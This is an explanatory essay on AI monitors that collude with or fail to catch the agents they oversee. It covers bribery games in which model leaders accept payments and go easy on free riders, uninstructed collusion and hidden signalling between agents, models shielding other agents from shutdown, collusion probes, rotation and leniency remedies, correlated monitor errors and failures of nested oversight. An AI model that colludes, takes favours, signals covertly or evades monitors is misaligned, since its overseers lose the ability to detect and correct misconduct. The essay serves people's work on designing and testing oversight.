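A game lasts 15 rounds. In each round, every player receives 10 points and decides how many to put into a shared pool. Each point in the pool returns 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 points to every player, depending on the version. The group as a whole gains from every contribution, but the contributor gets back less than it put in. Each player therefore does best by keeping its points and still collecting returns from what others contribute, which is called free riding. One player is the leader throughout and can fine the others.

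Baltaji and Varshney varied four other things:

- Members either could or could not send the leader points, with a private note attached. The leader decided separately whether to accept an offer and whom to fine, so taking a payment did not oblige it to be lenient.
- In some games with payments, a scripted member contributed nothing and offered the leader one point every round.
- With disclosure, all players saw past contributions, offers to the leader, whether the leader accepted them, and fines. Without it, they did not.
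- All players had instructions to maximise their own earnings. Some leaders also had instructions to maximise the group's earnings, and some had instructions to put the group first if the two conflicted.

Luna's leaders were much milder towards free riders that offered them something. These are the average fines in points, without disclosure:

| Leader's instructions | Free riders that made no offer | Free riders that made an offer |
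|---|---|---|
| Own earnings only | 7.7 | 1.8 |
| Own and group earnings | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| Group earnings first | 2.3 | 0.7 |

Since members chose whether to make an offer, the gap could partly reflect other differences between those that did and those that didn't. But it appeared under all three instructions, with and without disclosure, and the leaders' responses affected what members did next. Members who avoided a fine by making an offer went on offering and free riding in 75 to 83 per cent of cases. When the leader rejected an offer, the member contributed between 1.2 and 2.9 points more in the next round.

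The next table gives the percentage change in the group's total earnings. The first two columns of figures compare games with and without payments, and the last two compare games with and without disclosure. An asterisk marks changes that were not statistically significant.

| Model and leader's instructions | Allowing payments, nothing disclosed | Allowing payments, all disclosed | Adding disclosure, payments allowed | Adding disclosure, scripted free rider present |
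|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna, own earnings only | −8.4 | −20.2 | −7.3 | −15.2 |
| Luna, own and group earnings | −5.9 | −11.4 | −1.5* | −12.4 |
| Luna, group earnings first | −5.5 | −8.4 | −2.0* | −3.5* |
| Haiku, own earnings only | −11.5 | −6.6 | +3.7* | −4.5 |
| Haiku, own and group earnings | −3.7* | −1.5* | +0.8* | −6.1 |
| Haiku, group earnings first | −3.7* | −1.5* | +9.1 | −8.6 |

Haiku's groups lost points for a different reason. Their members hardly ever tried to pay the leader, and leaders usually imposed heavier fines on the few that did. But leaders that considered only their own earnings also raised fines for members that had offered nothing, by enough to hurt the group, and contributions fell. Baltaji and Varshney conclude that a leader has to both resist payments and set sensible fines.

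Haiku resisted payments, but this did not make its groups richer. When the leader had orders to put the group first, payments were allowed and nothing was disclosed, Haiku's groups earned 63 points a round and Luna's earned 92. Scoring leaders by group earnings can therefore rank a corruptible leader above a harsh one. A principal who wants to know which workers broke the rules would rank Haiku above Luna.

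### Why disclosure backfired

Disclosure significantly reduced earnings in six of the twelve comparisons in the table and raised them in one. Five of the six reductions were in games with the scripted free rider. In Luna's groups, members could see that others paid the leader, contributed nothing and went unpunished, and their own offers to the leader tripled or quadrupled. In Haiku's groups, seeing a persistent free rider seems to have been enough to discourage members, even when the leader fined it.

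Introducing the scripted free rider cut the earnings of Luna's groups by 15 to 19 per cent without disclosure and by 20 to 26 per cent with it. Some of this loss is the contribution that one member no longer made. Baltaji and Varshney estimate that the other players' reactions account for 2 to 9 percentage points of the loss without disclosure and 11 to 17 with it.

Competition authorities know this problem. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes how the European Commission made container shipping companies stop announcing planned price rises, because the announcements let them signal to one another. The effect depends on who receives the information. In the bribery game, only the players received it, and none of them could remove the leader. A principal that sees the payments can replace a monitor that takes them,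 and it doesn't need to show the workers how lenient the monitor has been.

Letting the workers vote might not solve this either. Hurwicz's hope that voters will remove a bad supervisor depends on voters who sometimes disagree. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) added elections to a similar game. When all the agents came from one model family, the first manager they elected stayed in power indefinitely.

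The leader in the bribery game also differs from most monitors because it is a player. It receives points, contributes to the pool, shares the proceeds and is told to maximise its earnings. A monitor that only reads logs earns no points, and a company would not normally tell it to maximise its own gains. The leader also sees every contribution exactly, so the game tests willingness to punish rather than skill at detection. The results are most relevant where the monitor works alongside the agents it checks, draws on the same budget, or is rated by them.

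### Screening outcomes and reading messages

Baltaji and Varshney could read every offer in their game, but a company that suspects collusion has to search for it. It can examine the agents' results, their messages to each other, or the models' internal activity.

Screening outcomes means looking for results that honest agents would be unlikely to produce. *Colosseum* (2026), a tool for auditing groups of cooperating agents, measures regret, the gap between the result a group reached and the best one available to it. It combines this with a judge's score for how collusive the agents' behaviour looks. A principal can screen monitors by comparing their verdicts on the same tasks. If a worker's usual monitor flags 1 per cent of them and other monitors flag 4 per cent, something is wrong with the usual monitor.

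The comparison doesn't show why the usual monitor is failing. Idowu and colleagues point out that agents with similar training may act alike without any coordination. Similarly trained monitors may also all miss the same thing without coordinating. The usual monitor might be colluding, unskilled, or lenient without getting anything in return, like the models that protected other agents from shutdown. The principal has good reason to replace the monitor in any case, but it needs to know the cause before it can judge whether the worker should be replaced too.

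Messages can reveal collusion if the agents discuss it openly, but often they don't. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026) examined one set of simulations in which agents had colluded without being told to. The agents explicitly mentioned colluding in only 2 of the 229 collusive episodes. The researchers also built a blackjack game in which one agent counts cards and tips off a teammate through ordinary table talk. According to Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?*, Claude Sonnet 5, when told to look for suspicious behaviour, classified every game as collusion, including the honest ones.

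### Reading the models' activations

Rose and colleagues therefore examined the models' activations, the long lists of numbers a model produces as it processes text. A probe is a small classifier, trained in this case to distinguish the activations of colluding agents from those of honest ones. Since collusion involves a group, they ran a probe on each agent and combined the scores. One method, for example, takes the highest score in the group, while another checks whether a few agents' scores stand apart from the rest. No method was best in every case, and statistical theory gives little reason to expect one to be, because the right choice depends on how many agents collude and how strong the signal is.

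The researchers trained the probes on simulated committee meetings, then applied them to blackjack without retraining. The best method scored between 0.99 and 1.00 on each of four open-weight models, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. The probes worked only partially when nobody had instructed the agents to collude. A company also needs access to a model's activations to use the probes. It has that access for its own models and open-weight ones, but not for a model it rents from a developer.

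Near-perfect scores like these may be misleading. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, identified three pitfalls in testing such probes. They ran 2,500 simulated committees and 1,476 code reviews. In a typical committee, three to eight agents talk for four rounds, then vote between a fair option and a target option that the colluders among them have secret instructions to push through.

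The first pitfall is scoring a probe after the result is known. A trivial rule that flags a committee if anyone voted for the target scored 0.990 after the vote, but had no votes to check beforehand. The scores of two language models that read the discussion dropped from 0.97 to 0.67 when they had to judge before the vote.

In earlier tests, every colluder had instructions to collude and no honest agent did, so a probe could do well by detecting the instructions rather than collusion. Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the same instructions and refused to follow them. A probe trained by the method of Rose and colleagues did not distinguish the refusers from the colluders, scoring 0.46. A probe whose training examples included refusers scored 1.00, but its score fell to 0.61 when the researchers removed the instructions from the text the model was processing. In three repeats with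 other models or tasks, it fell only to between 0.75 and 0.80, so the instructions explain most of the signal but not all of it. The blackjack players also had instructions to collude, so the same doubt applies to that result.

Comparisons between probes and monitors that read messages can also mislead, because the two may have access to different evidence. Mohsin and Rahman built the best reader of public positions they could, and it caught 5 per cent of collusion attempts at a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, against 86 per cent for the better probe. The reader failed mainly because the public discussion contained so little evidence. In 57 per cent of the attempts, no colluder argued for the target in public before the vote. The probe had access to the secret instructions through the activations.

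The researchers tested whether activations also reveal a decision to collude by giving agents identical instructions and letting each choose whether to join in. A probe trained on these choices still scored 0.73 with the instructions removed. In ordinary use it caught 45 per cent of attempts at a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. If one group in 1,000 colluded, about 4 per cent of the probe's alarms would be real, so it could help select groups to investigate, but an alarm alone would not be enough to assign blame.

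A probe that detects instructions is still useful when the principal can't see them, for example when an outsider has slipped them to an agent. It helps much less against a monitor that has gradually come to side with a worker. When Mohsin and Rahman applied their probe to recorded cases of uninstructed collusion, it did no better than guessing. A simple word-counting program scored 0.89, because the agents in those cases had discussed the collusion openly. Reading messages and reading activations therefore catch different kinds of collusion, and a company with access to both should use both.

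### Rotation

Human institutions have tried to prevent collusion for centuries, and Idowu and colleagues list methods that AI developers might borrow from them. These proposals are mostly untested on AI monitors, though recent experiments are relevant to some of them.

Regulators often rotate staff so that no inspector becomes too close to a company. The condition for repeated dealing shows why this might work. If a worker and a monitor expect 19 more rounds together and each favour is worth 1, the monitor would lose favours worth 19 by reporting. If the principal instead picks one of 20 monitors at random for each round, the two meet in one round out of 20 on average, so the monitor would lose favours worth 0.95, and a reward of 1 for reporting is enough to outweigh them.

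This arithmetic assumes that a worker rewards only the monitor that helped it. A human inspector who moves to a new factory has to build new friendships. But if the workers are all copies of one model, they may all treat a lenient monitor well, which would make the favours at stake worth 19 again. Workers with a shared message board could also tell one another which monitors to reward.

Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, tested what happens when a colluding agent gets a new partner. The agents played the kind of game that Luo and colleagues studied, in which they check each other under a rule they can't satisfy. Cahyono saved the history of 45 pairs, 15 for each of three models, at the point where both agents had accepted unread work twice. One agent in each pair was then replaced with a copy that had no memory of the game.

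Where the reward for matching verdicts had stopped, the fresh agent never accepted unread work. Its experienced partner still did so in 73 per cent of its verdicts with GPT-6-Luna, 99 per cent with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 56 per cent with Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Where the reward continued, most pairs soon colluded again:

| Model | Runs that colluded again within five rounds, one agent replaced | The same, both agents replaced |
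|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 15 of 30 | 2 of 15 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 13 of 15 | 4 of 15 |

Collusion returned in 69 of 90 runs even when the newcomer came from a different model. Rotation can therefore spread collusion if the monitor that moves on keeps its memory. Wiping both agents' memories after the reward had stopped ended the collusion, but a reset also erases whatever made a monitor good.

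Punishment did not work reliably either. An unexplained fine of 10 points for accepting unread work left the rate of collusion at 66 per cent or more in all three models. Adding a message that named the violation reduced the rate to 19 per cent in GPT-6-Luna, but only to 82 and 86 per cent in the other two. These agents weren't trading favours, and accepting a good summary is a reasonable response to an impossible rule. The experiment therefore shows how persistent a shared habit can be, but it doesn't test whether rotation would break up an exchange of favours.

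### Leniency for the first to report

Competition authorities offer immunity to the first member of a cartel that confesses. When the European Commission fined a group of truck makers €2.93 billion in 2016, MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel. The offer works by making each member afraid that another will confess first.

Suppose a monitor and a worker collude, and the arrangement is worth 3 to each of them in future favours, but each would lose 10 if the other confessed. An agent that believes the other will confess with probability q can expect 3(1 − q) − 10q from staying silent. Confessing first brings only immunity, a payoff of 0, so it is the better choice once q exceeds 3/13, or about 23 per cent. With a penalty of 50, the threshold falls to about 6 per cent. Harsher penalties increased the reward needed to get a monitor to report, but they help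 here because a monitor that stays silent now risks being penalised too.

The race to confess depends on rivalry between the agents, and two copies of one model trained on the same rewards may have no separate interests. Idowu and colleagues raise further problems. Agents could make false accusations, or take turns colluding and confessing to collect the reward. A principal may struggle to verify a confession, because an agent can't hand over incriminating letters as proof. Agents that have drifted into collusion may have nothing to confess, because their notes don't describe it as collusion.

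A confessing agent also needs a safe way to reach the principal, and the agents in July's evaluation did not find one. *Breaking the Secret* (2026) proposes ring signatures, which prove cryptographically that a message came from a member of a group without revealing which one. Once the system's manager confirms the collusion, the reward goes to an anonymous address. This hides the informant's name, but if only two agents were involved, the accused one can work out who informed on it. With a single monitor and a single worker, the random interventions that Chassang and Padró i Miquel proposed would protect the informant better.

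### Separation of duties and limits on private channels

Both remaining remedies aim to leave the worker with nothing to offer the monitor. Idowu and colleagues recommend that the people who tune agents for performance should not also set the thresholds for detecting collusion. The same separation makes sense between monitors and workers. Workers can't easily reward a monitor that shares no budget with them, gets no ratings from them and earns nothing from their output. In the simple condition, k is then close to zero, so even a small reward for reporting is enough.

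A principal can also make collusion harder by limiting the monitor's discretion. Tirole argued that organisations rely on rigid rules partly because a supervisor with no discretion has no favours to grant. A monitor that must report every disabled test can't offer to overlook one, and the principal can easily check whether it followed the rule. But the rule also produces many pointless reports, because the monitor must flag even the tests that the worker had good reason to disable.

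Limiting private channels makes deals harder to arrange. The principal can block direct messages between workers and monitors, or route them through a gateway, as Anthropic did for its team of a thousand agents. But monitors sometimes need to ask a worker what it was trying to do, and the agents can still communicate through shared files.

A limit on messages can also do harm if it keeps evidence from the monitor. In the games that Luo and colleagues and Cahyono studied, the cap on message length made honest checking impossible, and the agents learned to do without checking. When Cahyono told pairs that were already colluding that they could now send complete logs, and planted faulty work, the pairs accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases. A company can limit messages without withholding evidence by having the harness deliver the full log to the monitor, so that the worker doesn't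 need to write to the monitor.

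## Redundant monitors and the mistakes they share

Monitors that never collude with a worker can still fail together, because they can make the same mistakes. This limits how much it helps to run several monitors and compare their verdicts, which is the most obvious remedy for an unreliable monitor.

Suppose a company has three monitors and each misses 20 per cent of violations, roughly the best auditors' miss rate on sandbagging. If their misses are unrelated, all three miss the same violation 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8 per cent of the time. A fourth monitor would cut this to 0.16 per cent. Few other ways of improving oversight take so few resources, but the calculation depends entirely on the assumption that the misses are unrelated.

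### The common-cause formula

Engineers who design backup systems for nuclear plants have the same problem, since one cause can disable every backup at once. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission groups components that are likely to fail together, usually because they have a similar mission, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. Three copies of one model that read the same log with the same instructions are alike in all of these ways.

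The simplest way to calculate the effect is the beta-factor model. As PTC's *Beta Factor Model* explains, it assumes that a common cause disables every component in the group. If each of n monitors misses a share m of violations, and a share β of those misses has a common cause, then approximately

joint miss = βm + ((1 − β)m)ⁿ.

The first term covers violations that all the monitors miss for the same reason, and the second covers those they all happen to miss for separate reasons. Only the second term shrinks as the company adds monitors, so the joint miss rate can never fall below the first term, which is 6 per cent when m = 20 per cent and β = 0.3.

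| Number of monitors | All miss, unrelated errors | All miss, β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 per cent | 20 per cent |
| 2 | 4 per cent | 8.0 per cent |
| 3 | 0.8 per cent | 6.3 per cent |
| 5 | 0.03 per cent | 6.0 per cent |
| 10 | 0.00001 per cent | 6.0 per cent |

After the third monitor, the company gains almost nothing by buying more and would do better to make the existing ones less alike. Cutting β from 0.3 to 0.1 would lower the joint miss rate of three monitors to 2.6 per cent, while halving each monitor's own miss rate would lower it to 3.0 per cent.

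A principal can estimate β with covert tests. Of 1,000 planted violations, about 8 should get past all three monitors if they are unrelated, and about 63 if β is 0.3. The difference is easy to see at these rates, but not when a company claims extreme reliability. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail. To check a joint miss rate of one in a million, a company would have to plant several million violations. The estimate also leaves out any blind spots the monitors share for misconduct that nobody thought to plant.

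### How many flags should count as an alarm

The company also must decide what to do when its monitors disagree. The next table compares three rules for doing this, applied to three monitors that each miss 20 per cent of violations and wrongly flag 5 per cent of harmless runs. The last two columns assume that 30 per cent of each monitor's misses and 30 per cent of its false alarms have a common cause. All figures are percentages.

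| Rule | Misses, unrelated errors | False alarms, unrelated errors | Misses, β = 0.3 | False alarms, β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any flag counts | 0.8 | 14.3 | 6.3 | 11.6 |
| Majority decides | 10.4 | 0.7 | 11.6 | 1.9 |
| All three must flag | 48.8 | 0.01 | 42.1 | 1.5 |

If one flag is enough to raise an alarm, a violation gets through only when all three monitors miss it, but one mistaken monitor can cause a false alarm. Under majority rule, a violation gets through when at least two monitors miss it, which happens 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4 per cent of the time. The majority misses about half as many violations and raises about a seventh as many false alarms as a single monitor.

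In the earlier example of 100,000 runs, 1 per cent of them bad, the any-flag rule would catch 992 of the 1,000 bad runs but also flag about 14,100 harmless ones, so only 7 per cent of its alarms would be real. Majority rule would catch 896 bad runs and wrongly flag about 720 harmless ones, so 55 per cent of its alarms would be real. If the monitors share mistakes, majority rule's figure falls to about a third. Shared mistakes thus do the most damage to what each rule does best, multiplying the any-flag rule's misses by eight and nearly tripling majority rule's false alarms.

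The best rule depends on what happens after an alarm. If an alarm only sends the run to another automatic check, the company can let a single flag raise it. If an alarm stops the worker or wakes an engineer, majority rule is probably better. Layered monitors that pass only flagged cases upward in effect follow the all-must-flag rule, and three such layers miss nearly half of the violations.

### Twenty-seven programs that failed together

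Software engineers hoped for the same benefit from redundancy long before AI monitors existed. In N-version programming, which dates from 1978, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. The method assumes that programmers who work separately make unrelated mistakes.

In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it. Knight and Leveson accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on a million more cases and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference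 program.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9 per cent of cases. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same case about 126 times in the million test cases. This happened 1,255 times, and in two cases eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis that the failures were independent, with a test statistic of 100.51 against a threshold of 2.33.

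About half of the faults affected more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the wrong answer in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. The specification was clear on both points, and the shared faults occurred across both universities, so neither ambiguity nor a common teacher explains them.

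The experiment used one short program, written mostly by people with little professional experience. Knight and Leveson concluded that redundancy may deliver less reliability than the theory predicts, not that it is useless. Testing each version separately would not have revealed the problem, because every program had passed its acceptance test.

### Why separate work leads to shared failures

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already offered an explanation: some inputs are harder than others for everyone. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on input x. Two programs chosen separately both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, as Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, set it out, this gives

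P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term is the probability that both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The variance measures how much difficulty varies between inputs, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise, the two programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even though their programmers never communicated.

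Suppose that 80 per cent of violations are blatant and each monitor misses 5 per cent of those, while the other 20 per cent are subtle and each monitor misses 80 per cent of them. A single monitor misses 20 per cent overall. If the monitors' errors are independent within each group, two monitors both miss 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 13 per cent of violations, and three all miss about 10 per cent. If all violations were equally hard to catch, those figures would be 4 and 0.8 per cent. Nearly all the violations that every monitor misses are subtle, and these are the ones a company most needs help with.

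For large numbers of monitors, this model predicts a lower joint miss rate than the common-cause formula does. Each monitor has some chance of catching a subtle violation, so about 2 per cent of violations would get past a group of ten monitors. The joint miss rate stops falling only if some violations are certain to get past every available monitor.

The model also shows how two monitors could share fewer misses than they would if their misses were independent. If two groups of programmers use different methods, inputs that are hard for one may be easy for the other. Suppose half of all violations appear in the worker's commands and half in its messages. One monitor misses 5 per cent of the violations in commands and 35 per cent of those in messages, and the other does the reverse. Each still misses 20 per cent overall, but both miss the same violation in only 0.05 × 0.35 = 1.75 per cent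 of cases, less than half of the 4 per cent expected under independence.

### Correlated mistakes in language models

Two studies from 2025 measured how far language models share their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards that together covered over 350 models. For every pair of models, it measured how often both chose the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong.

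When both models in a pair answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on the Helm leaderboard, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, the figures were 42 per cent and 13 per cent. Models from the same developer made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even from different developers. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on more than 99 per cent of the questions that both got wrong.

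This measure does not translate directly into a β for monitors, because it measures how often two models err in the same way on questions both got wrong. A monitor that outputs only "clean" or "violation" can err on a given case in just one way, so the relevant figure is how often two monitors err on the same case.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that takes both into account. Two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will agree on at least 81 per cent of questions by chance, so their measure, called CAPA, counts only the agreement beyond chance:

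CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A CAPA score of 0 means that two models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 means complete agreement. Among 130 models, those with higher accuracy also had higher CAPA scores with models of similar ability from other developers. If this trend continues, when a company upgrades all its monitors, each one may miss less, but their remaining misses may overlap more.

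Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge the free-text answers of 39 others without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. Much of that could arise because good models resemble good judges. But a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers accounted for accuracy, so models' bias towards their own work extends to the work of similar models. One Qwen judge marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67 per cent of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version, by 51 to 41 per cent.

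The most direct measurement for a panel of monitors comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven developers, among them Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority verdict of 100 people served as the correct answer. Kohli then calculated how many independent judges the panel was worth. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation φ, the number is

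effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding more judges of the same kind would never raise this above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items; if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. Even when the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9 per cent of the time. Its majority verdict was right on 72.0 per cent of items, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single judge. In two further datasets of this kind, the best judge clearly beat the panel.

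Kohli's figures also show a weakness of the common-cause formula. The judges were wrong on about 32 per cent of items on average. In the formula, β has to be about 0.16 to match how often all nine were wrong together, but about 0.5 to match how often two of them were. Several judges, but not all, shared many of the mistakes, and the formula does not allow for this. A company should therefore measure shared misses on the full set of monitors it plans to use, because an estimate from pairs would make a large panel look worse than it is.

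Ambiguous sentence pairs can't be the main explanation for the judges' shared mistakes, because the panel was worth only 2.7 votes on the items where at least 80 per cent of people agreed. On some of the ambiguous pairs, though, the judges may have shared a defensible reading that most people rejected. Judging sentences is also very different from reading an agent's log, and none of the nine models is among today's strongest. Nobody seems to have published the same measurement for newer models, but the trend that Goel and colleagues and Kim and colleagues found gives no reason to expect them to be more independent.

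### Agreement when some monitors may lie

The voting rules above assume that the principal collects every verdict itself. Sometimes monitors have to reach a joint decision without the principal, for example when they must stop a worker within seconds and no central program is available. A faulty monitor can then send conflicting messages to different monitors, which is worse than giving a wrong verdict.

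*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes this problem in terms of generals who surround a city and communicate only by messenger. A commander sends an order to the other generals. Any of them, including the commander, may be traitors, and traitors may do anything. All loyal generals must follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the commander's order.

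Three participants can't guarantee agreement if even one of them is faulty. Suppose monitor A examines a log and sends its verdict to B and C. B hears "violation" from A, but C reports that A told it "clean". Either C is lying or A gave them different verdicts, and B can't tell which. Since A may be honest, B has to act on "violation". By the same reasoning, C has to act on "clean" if that is what A told it, whatever B reports. If A is faulty, it can therefore make B and C act differently even though both are honest.

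A fourth monitor solves this. A sends its verdict to B, C and D. Each of them forwards the verdict it received to the other two, then acts on the majority of its three reports. If D misreports A's verdict, B and C still have two correct reports each. If A sends conflicting verdicts, B, C and D all have the same set of reports and reach the same decision.

A group needs at least 3f + 1 members to tolerate f faulty ones. Lamport and his co-authors proved this from the case of three generals, who cannot cope with even one traitor. If nine generals could cope with three traitors, then three generals could cope with one by each playing the part of three of the nine. The number of messages rises quickly as the group grows. Under the paper's method, four members need 9 messages for each decision, and seven members, who can tolerate two faults, need 156.

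The limit applies only when members can misquote one another. If nobody can forge signatures, the problem can be solved for any number of traitors. C cannot invent a verdict from A, and if A signs conflicting verdicts, B and C can expose it by comparing them.

Copies of one model also undermine the other part of the guarantee, the number f of faulty monitors that the group can tolerate. With ten monitors, f is three. If each monitor has a 5 per cent chance of being faulty, independently of the rest, four or more are faulty only about 0.1 per cent of the time. But if all ten are copies of one model, and that model has a 5 per cent chance of containing a serious flaw, the guarantee fails about fifty times as often. A principal with ten monitors should therefore use no more than three copies of any one model. The group then needs at least four different models, and it can withstand a flaw in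 one of them.

Signatures and a perfect agreement protocol can't correct a monitor's mistaken verdict, because they only ensure that the honest monitors act on the same one. If one monitor honestly examines a log, misses a violation and sends its verdict to the others, the other honest monitors will follow its mistake.

### Monitors in a chain

A company may also use monitors one after another when the agent it wants to check is more capable than any monitor it trusts. In nested oversight, a trusted monitor checks a slightly stronger model. If that model passes, it becomes the monitor for an even stronger one, and so on up to the agent the company wants to use.

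Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often this would work. They had pairs of models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from deceiving it, and gave every model a rating in each role on the Elo scale that chess uses. The Guard's chance of winning one game is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating)/400)).

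A Guard wins 50 per cent of the time against an equally rated opponent, and about 9 per cent of the time when it is rated 400 points lower. Every step in the chain has to succeed, so the chance that the whole chain succeeds is the product of the chances at each step. Five steps that each succeed 90 per cent of the time give 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent.

Adding a step to the chain makes each step easier but creates another chance to fail. Suppose an agent is 500 points stronger in general than the trusted monitor, but monitoring is the easier task and gives the monitor a 200-point advantage at equal strength. The gap for a single check is then 300 points, and the check succeeds 15 per cent of the time. With one intermediate model, the gap at each of the two steps is 50 points. Each step succeeds 43 per cent of the time, and the whole chain succeeds 18 per cent of the time. With two intermediate models,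 the chain's success rate falls to 16 per cent. If the agent would have the advantage at equal strength, a single check is best.

Engels and colleagues also estimated the best achievable results for an agent 400 points stronger in general than the first monitor:

| Game | The Guard's task | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7 per cent |
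| Mafia | Find the secret enemy in a group | 13.5 per cent |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden fault in a program | 10.0 per cent |
| Wargames | Keep an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4 per cent |

The figure for debate is less impressive than it looks, since a judge who guesses is right half the time. The models date from early 2025 or before and played simplified games on instruction, so these percentages are weak evidence about today's monitors. The slopes of the ratings are more informative. In debate, greater general ability improved the judge's performance but not the debaters', whereas in Backdoor Code it helped the model hiding the fault more than the model looking for it. A company would want to know which pattern its own monitoring task follows before relying on a chain.

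Multiplying the chances assumes that the steps fail independently. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that real steps may depend on one another, which could make the result better or worse. If the five steps above always failed on the same occasions, and each still succeeded 90 per cent of the time, the whole chain would succeed 90 per cent of the time instead of 59. But a monitor that shares a blind spot with the model it checks is unlikely to keep that 90 per cent success rate.

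### What makes monitors differ, and what it costs

A company can vary its monitors in at least five ways.

| What differs | What it costs |
|---|---|
| Developer | Another supplier that sees the company's records, and another model to retest after every update |
| Training data | A training run and new tests, with a risk of lower accuracy |
| Inputs | Each monitor lacks context that might settle an ambiguous case |
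| Method | More calls to the model and a longer wait |
| Plain code instead of a model | Engineers' time, for a check that covers only what they wrote down |

Choosing a monitor from another developer is the easiest option and seems to achieve the least. In Kohli's panel, errors correlated at about 0.44 between models from the same developer and 0.39 between models from different ones, and each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different developers. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each developer, the panel's worth fell from 2.2 votes to 1.9. A second developer still helps against faults specific to one company, such as a bad update that reaches all its customers on the same day.

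Training monitors differently might do more, but there is little evidence yet. Developers rarely disclose their training data, so customers can't check how much of it two models share. They can, however, train a monitor further on their own labelled logs. Kohli calculates that halving the average correlation would raise the panel's worth to about 3.5 votes, but leaves open whether specialised training could halve it.

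Varying the monitors' inputs or methods is closer to the forced diversity that Popov and Littlewood describe. One monitor might read only commands, another the worker's reasoning, and a third only the finished files. Less context sometimes helps. *No One Monitor Fits All*, which compared five ways of monitoring across five models, found that a worker's reasoning could mislead judges about reward hacking. The best method on average across the models was a debate in which the judge saw only the debaters' arguments, not the worker's record. GPT-4o improved greatly with this method, while GPT-5 did well enough by reading the record directly. A company therefore has to test each combination of model and method, and one that performs slightly worse alone may still be worth adding if it catches what the others miss.

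Plain code is the kind of monitor that differs most from a language model. A short program can compare the list of active tests before and after a change and report any that have disappeared. It costs almost nothing to run, and arguments in the worker's record can't change its result. But it will not notice if the worker leaves a test in place and makes it meaningless.

Writing several such programs used to be the main expense. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that N versions cost about N times as much as one, and that language models have made them cheap enough for people to experiment with again. But if one model writes all the versions, they may share misunderstandings, as the students' programs did. An engineer can at least read a thirty-line check in full.

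## Monitors that are reset, forked or edited

Resetting, forking or editing a monitor can make its earlier test results out of date. These operations have no equivalent for human inspectors. Companies usually have good reasons for them, such as resetting a monitor to recover from a crash, forking it to handle more work or editing it to correct a fault. But the same operations can help someone make a monitor forget a case, see only part of the evidence or let more through.

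### What a reset erases

A monitor that returns to an earlier state loses its open cases, the warnings it has given and what it had learned about particular workers. Suppose it has to alert a person when a worker switches off a test for the third time. It records one offence on Monday and another on Tuesday, then crashes on Tuesday night and is restored to Sunday's state. When the worker switches off a test again on Wednesday, the monitor counts it as the first offence and alerts no one.

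A reset can also help by removing false information that a worker has planted in the monitor's notes, or by ending a bad habit. In Cahyono's experiment, wiping both agents' memories ended collusion once the reward for it had stopped.

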